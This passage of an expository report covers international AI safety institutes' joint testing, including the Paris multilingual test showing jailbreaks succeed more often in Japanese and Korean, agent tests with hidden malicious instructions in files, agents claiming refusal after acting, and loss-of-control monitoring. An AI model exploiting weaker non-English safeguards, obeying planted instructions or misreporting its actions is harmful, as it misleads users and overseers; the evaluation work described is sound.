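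Britain led a separate set of tests on hacking skills, using only Mistral Large. The British institute ran the 40 tasks of the Cybench benchmark ten times each in English and Korean. It also ran a French set of 13,000 prompts ten times each. The Network's introduction gives a total of over 130,000 prompts, counting each repetition separately. The members agreed on common instructions and software beforehand, which they had not fully done for the November pilot, and this saved time in comparing results. In Paris, they published no scores from the hacking tests.

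### The safety scores

Human graders judged that Model A gave acceptable answers to 85.1 per cent of requests on average and Model B to 73.7 per cent. Model A scored above 80 per cent in every language and Model B above 60 per cent, and both stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages "lag slightly behind English". "Slightly" understates the gap, because if a model's score falls from 90 per cent in English to 80 per cent in another language, speakers of that language get twice as many unacceptable answers.

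The models did worst on jailbreaking and best on intellectual property in most languages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models scored only about 50 per cent on jailbreaking. In the Japanese team's tests, jailbreak attempts on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. For the other model the figures were 33 and 23 per cent. The Korean team looked at 127 cases in which the model's answers differed between Korean and English. In 98 of them the attempt succeeded only in Korean, and in 29 only in English.

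French and English scores differed by about one point on average, but French scored 8 to 10 points lower on jailbreaking. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, scoring about 8 per cent below the best of them with Model A and about 14 per cent below with Model B. When asked about privacy in English, the models often gave a warning and then supplied the information anyway.

Some of the differences are too small to mean anything. On AnswerCarefully, one model scored 91.7 per cent in Japanese and 89.6 per cent in English, which the Japanese team reads as a hint that the model's Japanese answers were slightly safer. With 48 requests, the difference is one answer: 44 were acceptable in Japanese and 43 in English. The team asks for a larger set of requests.

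A larger difficulty is that the models often did not answer in the language of the request. The table shows some of these cases alongside the rate at which the AI grader and the human graders disagreed. Vij and colleagues give the exact rate only for the six languages where it was above 5 per cent.

| Language | Institute that graded it | Disagreement between AI and human graders | Observation from the graders |
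|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | 62% of answers in the AILuminate test were in English |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | The models scored 65% and 67% on jailbreaking |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | One model answered in English 35% of the time |
| French | France | 8.3% | Both models scored above 90% outside jailbreaking |
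| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | Four reviewers often disagreed with one another |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | The models rarely answered fully in Cantonese |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in a category |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Some answers drifted into Indonesian |
| English | Singapore | 5% or less | Privacy caused the most disagreement |

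The percentages may not all measure quite the same thing. France's team reports that people and the AI grader agreed in 97 per cent of tasks on whether an answer was acceptable, but disagreed about refusals in 8 per cent of tasks on two of the collections. The French figure of 8.3 per cent therefore seems to come largely from disagreements about what counts as a refusal, which do not affect the safety score.

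### How forty answers change a score

Japan's team published full counts for Japanese, so readers can trace how a disagreement affected the result. These are the grades for one model's answers to the 400 AILuminate requests in that language.

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader: acceptable | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| AI grader: unacceptable | 0 | 41 | 41 |
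| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

The safety score is the number of acceptable answers divided by the total. It is 359/400, or 89.8 per cent, with the AI grader's verdicts and 319/400, or 79.8 per cent, with the human verdicts. The number of unacceptable answers almost doubles under human grading, from 41 to 81. The other model's score drops less, from 97.3 to 92.5 per cent, so its lead grows from 7.5 points to nearly 13.

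Most disagreements between the AI and human graders, across all the languages, followed the pattern of this example from the privacy category. A user has a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model explains what condition the hair must be in and recommends consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer because it was factual and carried a warning, but the human graders rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to help the user go ahead.

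Ten points is about the size of the gap the institutes had set out to measure between English and the weaker languages. An institute that relied on the AI grader alone could have concluded that Japanese speakers were as well protected as English speakers. The Network reports that the automated results did look fairly similar across languages until people checked them.

The Japanese team thinks the AI grader shows promise as a screening tool because it never rejected an answer that people accepted (the zero in the table). But a screening tool saves work only if people can skip the answers it passes. This one passed 40 of the 81 bad answers, and 19 of 30 with the other model, so people would still have to read nearly everything.

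The AI grader's errors differed by language, so an institute could not correct every automated score by subtracting ten points. In the Japanese example, the grader counted 67 refusals where people counted 152. In Farsi it detected a refusal only at the start of an answer, but Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would seem rude. In Kiswahili, by contrast, Kenya's team found that the grader counted more refusals than people did and marked some safe answers as unsafe. The grader also flagged a story about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition when it was in Farsi and the hero had an Afghan name, but not another version of the same story.

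### The limits of human judgement

The exercise used human grades as its standard, but they were not very reliable. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had only one grader, and Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Graders could also see which model had written each answer and how the AI grader had judged it. Seeing the AI grader's verdict probably led some people to agree with it, in which case the true rate of disagreement is higher than the published one.

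The graders also treated warnings differently. The Cantonese grader passed an answer with instructions for making a fake video of a public figure because it included a warning and the guidelines seemed to allow this, but called the definition questionable. Graders in other languages rejected answers that gave harmful detail after a warning. Local law also complicated the grading. One request involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work, but its copyright had expired in 2016 in Canada, where the Cantonese grader was working.

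Despite these problems, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers rather than to the graders. The problems still make it unwise to rank the languages.

A model could also score high because it was incompetent. Some Telugu answers were gibberish, and graders often marked irrelevant answers as harmless because they contained nothing dangerous. As these models improve at Telugu, they may become more able to give harmful help, so their scores could fall even if nobody weakens the safeguards. The Canadian team thought a model that had not been properly tested in Telugu should usually say it did not understand, but the models hardly ever did.

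The exercise therefore supports fairly firmly the conclusions that good behaviour in English does not guarantee good behaviour in other languages, and that people who know the language have to check an automated grader. The Network warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The exercise tested only two models, mostly with a single run per language, which was too little to support either judgement. The tests also did not cover the dangers that most worried the speakers at IASEAI, such as loss of human control.

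### Two panels about the institutes

Outsiders had two chances to discuss the institutes' future during summit week. The first was "The Evolving Role of AI Safety Institutes in Uncertain Times: A New Wave Ahead?", on Sunday 9 February at Rice University's centre in Paris. Rice organised it with ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute on technology and society, and the Network of Centers, which links academic centres that study the internet. In the invitation he sent for the organisers, Armando Guio Español offered limited places in the room and a video link for everyone else, with registration for both, and promised participants a final agenda later. It is not known whether any institute sent a speaker.

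ITS Rio kept working on the subject. *Announcing the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil* presents a design by ITS Rio and the Brazilian Center for International Relations for a national institute that would draw on the experience of existing ones. Neither organisation says the idea came from the Paris panel.

The other panel was an official side event at the Sorbonne on 11 February. CeSIA, a French AI safety non-profit, organised it with Sorbonne University under the title "Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks". CeSIA planned to discuss the Network's first results and how the institutes could support scientific research. SCAI, the university's AI centre, announced that the British institute would take part and listed the French institute (INESIA) and the EU's AI Office as "subject to change".

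The British institute and the AI Office may both have attended, but the evidence is weak. In a later account, SCAI places unnamed representatives of the British and EU institutes at a conference at the OECD on 6 and 7 February, which it attributes to CeSIA. IASEAI held its conference there on those dates, so the writer seems to have treated two events as one. The account does not mention INESIA.

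Singapore's participation in another discussion that day is better documented. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French digital policy think tank, lists Denise Wong, co-director of the Singapore institute, on its AI safety panel with speakers from Microsoft, the OECD and the non-profit Partnership on AI. McDermid, the British safety engineer, also met people from the British, Canadian, French and Japanese institutes during the week.

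### From chatbots to agents

The third joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Agents can do more harm than a chatbot that gives bad advice, because they can send money or leak passwords themselves. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain again led the work on cyber security. The full report is *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

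Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the test. The tools were simulated, so a misbehaving agent could do no damage.

The tasks fell into three groups. In the first, the user asked for something harmful and the agent had to refuse. In the second, the user's request was innocent but a file or website contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent had to complete the request and ignore the instruction. In the third, the request was innocent but vague or risky. For example, a user might ask the agent to publish some posts from a file in which one post contained a password, and a safe agent would leave that post out or ask what to do. An agent that refused everything would therefore score badly, whereas it could do well on tests that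 mainly reward caution.

Having learned from Paris, the institutes used two AI graders instead of one, translated the instructions to the models and graders, and recorded separately whether an agent answered in the right language, made sense and invented facts. They also recorded whether its words matched its actions, since an agent can announce a refusal after doing the harmful thing. But they still let the human graders consult the AI graders' verdicts. After the previous exercise, Japan's team had recommended hiding these, which would have taken very little effort.

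The United States was again missing from the list of participants, though it remained a member of the Network and appeared on the membership list throughout 2026.

### New names and the first joint guidance

By then several institutes no longer had "safety" in their names. After Britain's change to "security", the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its title with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and Britain took the new role of coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the work as a way to build public trust and so help people adopt AI.

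Since the pilot, the Network had been comparing methods of measurement, and the new name describes that work accurately. It may also have helped keep Washington involved. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) says it will use the Network's discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for sound measurement. The drawback is that the name no longer indicates why governments should measure these systems. Bouverot had made a similar trade-off when she dropped the word "safety" for the summit.

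In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed points in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their purpose before they start, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give estimates of uncertainty. The list also includes the main lesson from Paris, that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. The members could not agree on how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, or on how much evaluators should publish when their methods might help someone misuse AI.

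The Network planned to meet at the India summit that month and met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, where it presented its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators, such as testing companies. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing suitable benchmarks, keeping results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and checking records for faults. No developer or government has to follow it. The members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

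Individual institutes also worked on questions left open in February. INESIA advised evaluators with little time or money to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The Paris exercise informed decisions about how to test, but the Network had ruled out using it to decide whether any model was fit for release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, cited the ten-language test as evidence in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on testing for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The Forum highlighted the weakness of automated grading in Japanese and Telugu. It also wrongly said that the institutes had translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. They had started with about 700 prompts, and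 6,000 was the total number of translations.

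## China's counterpart to the safety institutes

No Chinese institution took part in the Network's joint tests, although Mandarin was one of the ten languages tested. On 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They describe it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Its leading figures include some of the Chinese scientists who have warned most strongly about catastrophic risks from AI. But outside researchers have found no sign that it has its own staff or budget, and so far it has mainly held discussions with foreign experts.

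### The launch in Paris

Two members of the association organised the event: the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a state-backed laboratory, and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Tsinghua institute's account, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), gives the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". The fullest study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), calls the event "Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development", probably because the organisers presented an initiative under that name there. The organisers' own title fits the talks better, since many were about what AI can do.

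Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute and advises China's State Council, chaired the meeting. Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, praised the low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek and said that AI safety research was booming in China. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, divided progress toward AGI into five levels, from training a language model up to consciousness. He placed current systems on the border between the second level (alignment and reasoning) and the third (self-learning). Shen Weixing, a law professor, described China's plans for AI legislation and said that security should help innovation and not be an excuse for sacrificing development.

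Two speakers came from bodies connected to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Hu Guodong, who directs a laboratory there, talked about AI in farming, industry, consumer services and medicine. Wei Liang, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, listed the standards China was drafting.

The foreign speakers paid more attention to the dangers. Max Tegmark repeated his call from the IASEAI conference for safety checks on powerful AI before its release. He also had a small part in the association's history. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute, the earliest sign Singer and colleagues found that China might set one up.

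Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposed dividing the work by type of risk. He thought that preventing a loss of control over frontier AI depended mainly on coordination among the few countries that build it, whereas each government could deal with deepfakes and misinformation largely at home. He saw a limited role for the United Nations in managing such risks. This differed from the view of his hosts, as China prefers to negotiate on AI through the UN.

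More than 150 people registered to attend in person. The organisers report over 60 AI specialists among the participants and more than 140,000 online viewers. They name participants from the Carnegie Endowment, the Brookings Institution, the Frontier Model Forum and several British and American universities, but no foreign government officials.

### The six-point initiative

The association used the event to publish a proposal for international cooperation. Addressed to governments, safety institutes, companies and individuals, it called for:

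- a global framework for AI safety, with the UN as the central forum and the safety institutes leading discussion of common risks, so that the world knows about the most advanced systems and can curb dangerous models;
- joint efforts against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals;
- scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks;
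- more sharing of information on safety standards, regulation and research;
- international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
- help for developing countries in governing AI, including shared platforms for safety testing.

The item on red lines is the most striking. Safety was one adjective in a list in the summit's declaration, while this Chinese document, presented at a side event the same day, referred openly to existential risk. But the Chinese version of the item is weaker than the English one, because it calls for early warning about the systems it covers and does not mention thresholds. Governments would have to agree on a number or a test to set a threshold, but they could promise warnings without agreeing on either.

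The initiative contains no dates or funding amounts, and it places no duty specifically on Chinese developers. Its first item is also hard to reconcile with the policy of China's leading AI companies. The Chinese text of that item calls for the means to stop the distribution and operation of dangerous models. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and after that nobody can reliably stop people from sharing or running them. A former Chinese diplomat had defended this practice in Paris shortly before the launch, in front of its best-known critic.

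### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to London, now works at Tsinghua. She has done more than anyone else to explain CnAISDA abroad, although the association's website does not mention her. She spoke about it at "Governing in the Age of AI", a forum the Tony Blair Institute held at the Cercle de l'Union Interalliée, a private club in Paris. Her fellow panellists were Yoshua Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to the Biden administration on AI.

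The panel probably took place on Monday 10 February, the first day of the summit. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu leads, gives that date explicitly, as does Zhao's South China Morning Post report, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* says the panel took place ahead of a summit that started on Monday, which suggests Sunday 9 February but could also mean the hours before the leaders' sessions.

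This forum attracted far more politicians than the association's own launch. McDermid, the British safety engineer, doubted that he had ever been in a room with so many current and former ministers from so many countries. Matteo Renzi, the former Italian prime minister, gave the opening speech. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, and Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who announced the Network's language test that week, also spoke. McDermid was describing the whole meeting and the dinner afterwards, so it is unclear which ministers heard the safety panel.

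Fu began by thanking Bengio for the International AI Safety Report, which she called "very, very long". She said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and that she had not finished it. She then argued for open models, which speakers in this debate usually call "open source" even though most developers publish only the trained model and not the data behind it. She said outsiders have a better chance of finding and fixing a model's faults when they can examine it, and that the secrecy of the largest companies made people nervous. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

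Fu and Bengio largely agreed on the facts, although the BBC calls these exchanges heated. In an article published that week, Fu accepted that open models may be more vulnerable to misuse, just as Bengio accepted that they are easier to inspect. They disagreed about how to weigh the risk of misuse against the ease of inspection.

Bengio's argument is stronger for the most dangerous abilities. When researchers find a fault in an open model, it remains in every copy that people have already downloaded, and anyone who wants the fault can keep it. A company can also let a safety institute examine a closed model without releasing it publicly, as several companies agreed to do at Bletchley Park. Fu's argument is stronger for researchers without such access. Even the Network, backed by ten governments, used two open models for its language test.

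Fu was gloomy about cooperation between China and the United States. She recalled telling a 2019 round table in Beijing, attended by Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, that people would find a way to control AI if the two countries worked together. She had also warned that the machines were more likely to win if countries used advanced AI against each other. In Paris she described a graph with one line rising steeply for technology and another falling for relations between the two countries. She blamed the decline in relations on American efforts to block China's progress, and she listed geopolitical interference as a danger to AI safety, alongside the misuse of today's applications and the risks of future systems.

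Neither the BBC nor Fu's centre reports what Bengio said about this. Despite their quarrel over open models, Bengio and Fu both signed the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025, a statement by Chinese and Western experts that warned of AI systems escaping human control and called for red lines whose observance other countries could verify.

### Why China chose a network

Someone at the forum asked Fu why China had no AI safety institute. She answered that China had set up an equivalent, a network with government support. She said that many Chinese ministries, institutes and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network allowed all of them to take part.

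The Chinese name reflects this. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a Stanford study published five days before the launch, translates it as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "network" with "association", possibly to avoid confusion with the international Network. It also puts safety before development, reversing the Chinese order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. However, the organisers' report on the launch uses both orders in English.

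A further difficulty is that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Chinese officials use it for national security and cyber security, and Xi Jinping often speaks of balancing it with development. A Chinese institution that works on AI *anquan* may be studying how to keep control of advanced AI, or how to keep politically sensitive material out of a chatbot's answers.

The association has eight members:

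| Type | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Tsinghua University, Peking University, Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Think tanks under the industry ministry | CAICT, China Center for Information Industry Development |

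The China Center for Information Industry Development is a puzzling choice, since it has little connection with AI safety. It coordinates industry associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests among members who care more about safety.

During 2024, several Chinese groups seemed to be competing to become the national institute. New safety institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese one. The government settled this apparent rivalry by bringing together established institutions instead of choosing one of the groups. It left out the two new institutes, but Zeng Yi, who directs the one in Beijing, helped to build the association and also works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

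### Compared with the British institute

Canada, France and India also built their safety institutes out of existing organisations, so China is not alone in using a network. CnAISDA differs much more from the British institute, whose annual budget Singer and colleagues put at £50 million and full-time staff at over 100. They could find no dedicated staff, research team or budget for CnAISDA. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. When DigiChina looked at CnAISDA's website, it was only in English, had many broken links, and listed ten experts but not their roles or who was in charge.

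The British institute tests frontier models with their developers' agreement. CnAISDA does not test any itself, but three of its members, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, do. They look for material that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, and for dangers that British testers would also recognise, such as advice on making chemical weapons.

The Chinese state has legal power over AI developers, but it has not given that power to CnAISDA. Since 2023 Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to assess its safety, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. In that respect Chinese regulators have more power over developers than the British institute, which relies on voluntary agreements. Even the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CnAISDA's most technically capable member, has no known right to demand a rival's model before release,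 according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues. The laboratory also builds its own models, which would make it an awkward judge of its competitors.

The association's relationship with the government was unclear at its launch. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) called it semi-governmental. Fu and the organisers claimed official support, but no government representative had publicly endorsed the association by the time Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reviewed the launch, even though China had sent a vice-premier to the summit.

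### Sincere experts and a cautious state

Those who take CnAISDA seriously as a safety body point first to the people involved. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" by AI. He was speaking at home, at an event with strong government backing, so the remark is hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners. He and Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme risks, and Zeng signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In Paris, Zeng told ap Dafydd (2025), in *Paris AI Summit*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, that companies were completely wrong to avoid talking about safety, because AI can be both powerful and safe.

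The case for calling the association a diplomatic front rests on its loose structure and its focus on foreign audiences. A writer for the newsletter Geopolitechs who attended several side events in Paris described it as a loose network rather than a concrete organisation, with no secretariat or executive body. The writer added that its significance would be doubtful if it turned out to have no clear agenda, authority or resources, and expected it mainly to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. Its English-only website and launch abroad fit that description. Singer and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, also think the government probably supports it mostly to take part in international discussions.

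These readings are compatible, because the experts and the government can have different reasons for supporting the same body. Whether the experts have gained any influence over policy remains in dispute. Singer and colleagues see a hopeful sign in an April 2025 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials. The official summary of the meeting included a warning about unprecedented risks from AI and a call for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The timing is consistent with CnAISDA having had influence, but the evidence is weak, because the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which does not belong to the association.

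Singer and his co-authors also have a reason to be optimistic about the association. The Carnegie Endowment, which published their study, sent people to the launch and held a workshop in July 2025 with two of the Tsinghua centres involved. The researchers were less positive in October 2025, when they wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the association had taken "little substantive action" on global-scale risks.

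### Shanghai, July 2025

The association's next major public event came nearly six months after Paris, at the World AI Conference, China's main annual gathering on the technology, held in Shanghai from 26 to 28 July 2025. CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary session there on development and safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, this was the first time the conference had devoted a main session explicitly to AI safety.

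Huo Fupeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, told the session that several institutions had set up the association with government support. This was the first public confirmation from an official, and it came from a ministry that promotes growth rather than from the internet regulator, which enforces AI content rules. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. His warning matters more than most because CAICT advises the government and helps write Chinese standards.

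The session's most concrete product was a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had first signed in December 2024. Five of the six commitments stayed the same. The drafters expanded the sixth, a promise to advance frontier safety research, to include preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk situations. But they did not define those risks, and they removed the original references to AI agents and robots. They also added a seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue on AI safety.

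The only entirely new commitment was about dialogue, and a company can meet it by sending someone to a conference, without making its models safer. According to AI Frontiers, five more companies signed, but DeepSeek, which had signed in December, was missing from the second round.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member acting in its own name, produced the most substantial safety work at the conference. With Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, it published a framework for managing severe risks, with red lines and lower levels that serve as early warnings. The two organisations then checked 18 Chinese and foreign models against the framework for dangers including help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, without any formal agreement between the two countries'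 institutes.

### The association in 2026

At the 2025 conference, China also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, but so far it has not. Twenty-nine countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. Its programme mostly covers training and infrastructure for developing countries. That leaves room for a smaller body such as CnAISDA to talk to safety institutes.

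CnAISDA was still doing so on 18 July 2026, two days after the signing, when it held a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure during that year's World AI Conference. More than 70 people came, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. The organisers had named no foreign officials at the launch in Paris, so the association had moved closer to governments, at least in attracting them as an audience.

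The subjects had also become more technical. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. He named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's own thinking. Other speakers described a way to grade how mature a developer's safety practices are, and participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's standards.

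Triolo, who was at the conference, thinks foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's safety institute was. In his view, China is dividing the work among specialised bodies, as it does in semiconductors, with Shanghai building testing tools and Beijing working out which risks to test for. This fairly describes the members' work, but the problem remains that none of them is known to have the authority to examine a company's model before release.

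Graylin, writing in the same collection, found that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as obeying the rules, which are mainly about information control. Xi Jinping referred to loss of control over AI in his speech to the conference, apparently for the first time. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that this showed concern about misaligned AI in the sense safety researchers mean.

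### Joint testing

CnAISDA has not joined any known joint test with foreign safety institutes. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists no Chinese body among the participants in the ten-language exercise. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* shows that the Network had the same ten members after its December 2025 meeting as at its founding. In July 2026, CnAISDA said it planned to continue research on evaluation, promote standards and strengthen exchanges with other institutes, but it did not mention joint tests.

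Nobody has explained publicly why China was absent from the Network at the start. Individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings around its launch in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina lists the theories that circulated at the time: that Chinese bureaucracy was slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Geopolitechs reports a Chinese view that the Network was a Western attempt to set testing standards without China. The United States did lead the Network and China was outside it, but "Western" is a poor description of a group that includes Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea.

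Once CnAISDA existed, China could no longer be left out for lack of a counterpart. A month after the launch, the United States created a new obstacle by putting the Beijing Academy, a founding member of the association, on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. The listing makes technical work with the academy legally risky for Americans, though it does not forbid conversation.

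Smaller arrangements may be easier. Singapore has already worked with the Beijing Academy on red teaming. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also chairs a Chinese standards group that first met on 31 March 2026. At that meeting, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, he proposed that countries explore recognising one another's evaluation results. Each country could then test models at home, but would need good reason to trust how the others ran their tests.

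## Two invitation-only meetings on 9 February

Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two of the Chinese scientists behind CnAISDA, attended AI Safety Connect in Paris on Sunday 9 February, two days before the association's launch. This closed meeting was about how countries and companies could cooperate on AI safety. Elsewhere in the city that day, about 200 people attended the Paris AI Security Forum, which was about how to protect AI models from theft and misuse. The two programmes overlapped for five and a half hours.

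### The first AI Safety Connect

Cyrus Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe, who had earlier co-founded The Future Society, started AI Safety Connect as a series of events. According to *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM, they wanted non-profits, universities, companies, governments and investors to talk to one another. The Paris meeting was the first in the series and ran from 1:30 p.m. to 10:30 p.m. The OECD announced panels on international cooperation, coordination among the safety institutes, and safety at frontier AI companies.

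The guest list is only partly known. ITEdgeNews (2025), in an article that reads like a press release, names six experts: Xue, Zeng, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had spoken at the IASEAI conference earlier that week. Communications of the ACM describes the Paris speakers as coming from universities, non-profits and technology companies, and mentions governments only in connection with the second meeting. This is a little surprising, since one panel was about safety institutes, most of which are government bodies. An official may well have sat on that panel, but no name is known.

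It is also unclear who paid for the meeting. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the database that Hodes launched there, and it sponsored a later meeting in the series. The institute's president, Tegmark, and one of its co-founders, Tallinn, were among the six named guests.

### How GRASP matches risks to tools

The database is called GRASP, short for Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness. It builds on MIT's AI Risk Repository, one of the long lists of AI risks that researchers had already compiled, by linking each risk to the known ways of reducing it. *AI safety solutions mapping*, a post on the OECD's AI website, divides the risks into eight areas: discrimination and toxic output, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, wider social and environmental harm, system failures, loss of control, and the race to build advanced AI.

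*Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) describes how the entries are organized. An entry about a risk defines it, describes what makes it more likely, and links to related risks and possible remedies. An entry about a remedy describes how it works, the tools or policies that put it into practice, and its limitations. Remedies still under development have their own entries, which describe the state of the research. Tags on every entry record the kind of harm, the kind of AI, and whether the issue arises before or after a system's release.

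Suppose an official wants to know what anyone can do about loss of control. Hodes and Corruble define this as people losing the ability to direct what an AI system does, for example because it pursues goals they cannot override. The official reads this definition, then the causes, and can use the tags to look only at AI agents or only at systems already in use. The official then follows the links to remedies. *AI safety solutions mapping* gives two for this risk. Continuous monitoring looks for anomalies and for signs that a system is acting on its own, and containment automatically isolates a system that behaves in a worrying way. The official can then open the article on containment to see how it works and what its limitations are.

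Automatic containment can isolate only what the monitoring has detected, so an official who counted the two as independent safeguards would be too optimistic. GRASP does not show how well either safeguard works, because it mainly catalogues remedies; evaluating their effectiveness is left to other studies.

Hodes and Corruble hope that gaps in the database will show governments where to spend money. They suggest that a risk with no listed remedy probably needs research or regulation. This would be a good guide if the database were close to complete, but in March 2025 it had about 80 articles on risks and remedies together, so a missing remedy may only mean that nobody has written the article yet. Conversely, a risk with a dozen listed remedies may still be unsolved.

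The publicity gave higher figures, with ITEdgeNews reporting more than 80 types of risk and over 200 solutions at the launch. Both counts may be right, since one article can describe several solutions, but a visitor would have found far fewer than 200 separate entries. Hodes and Corruble also promise a database of the organisations and researchers working on each problem in their summary, but their chapter on future plans lists it as something still to add.

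### Who built it, and what the governments approved

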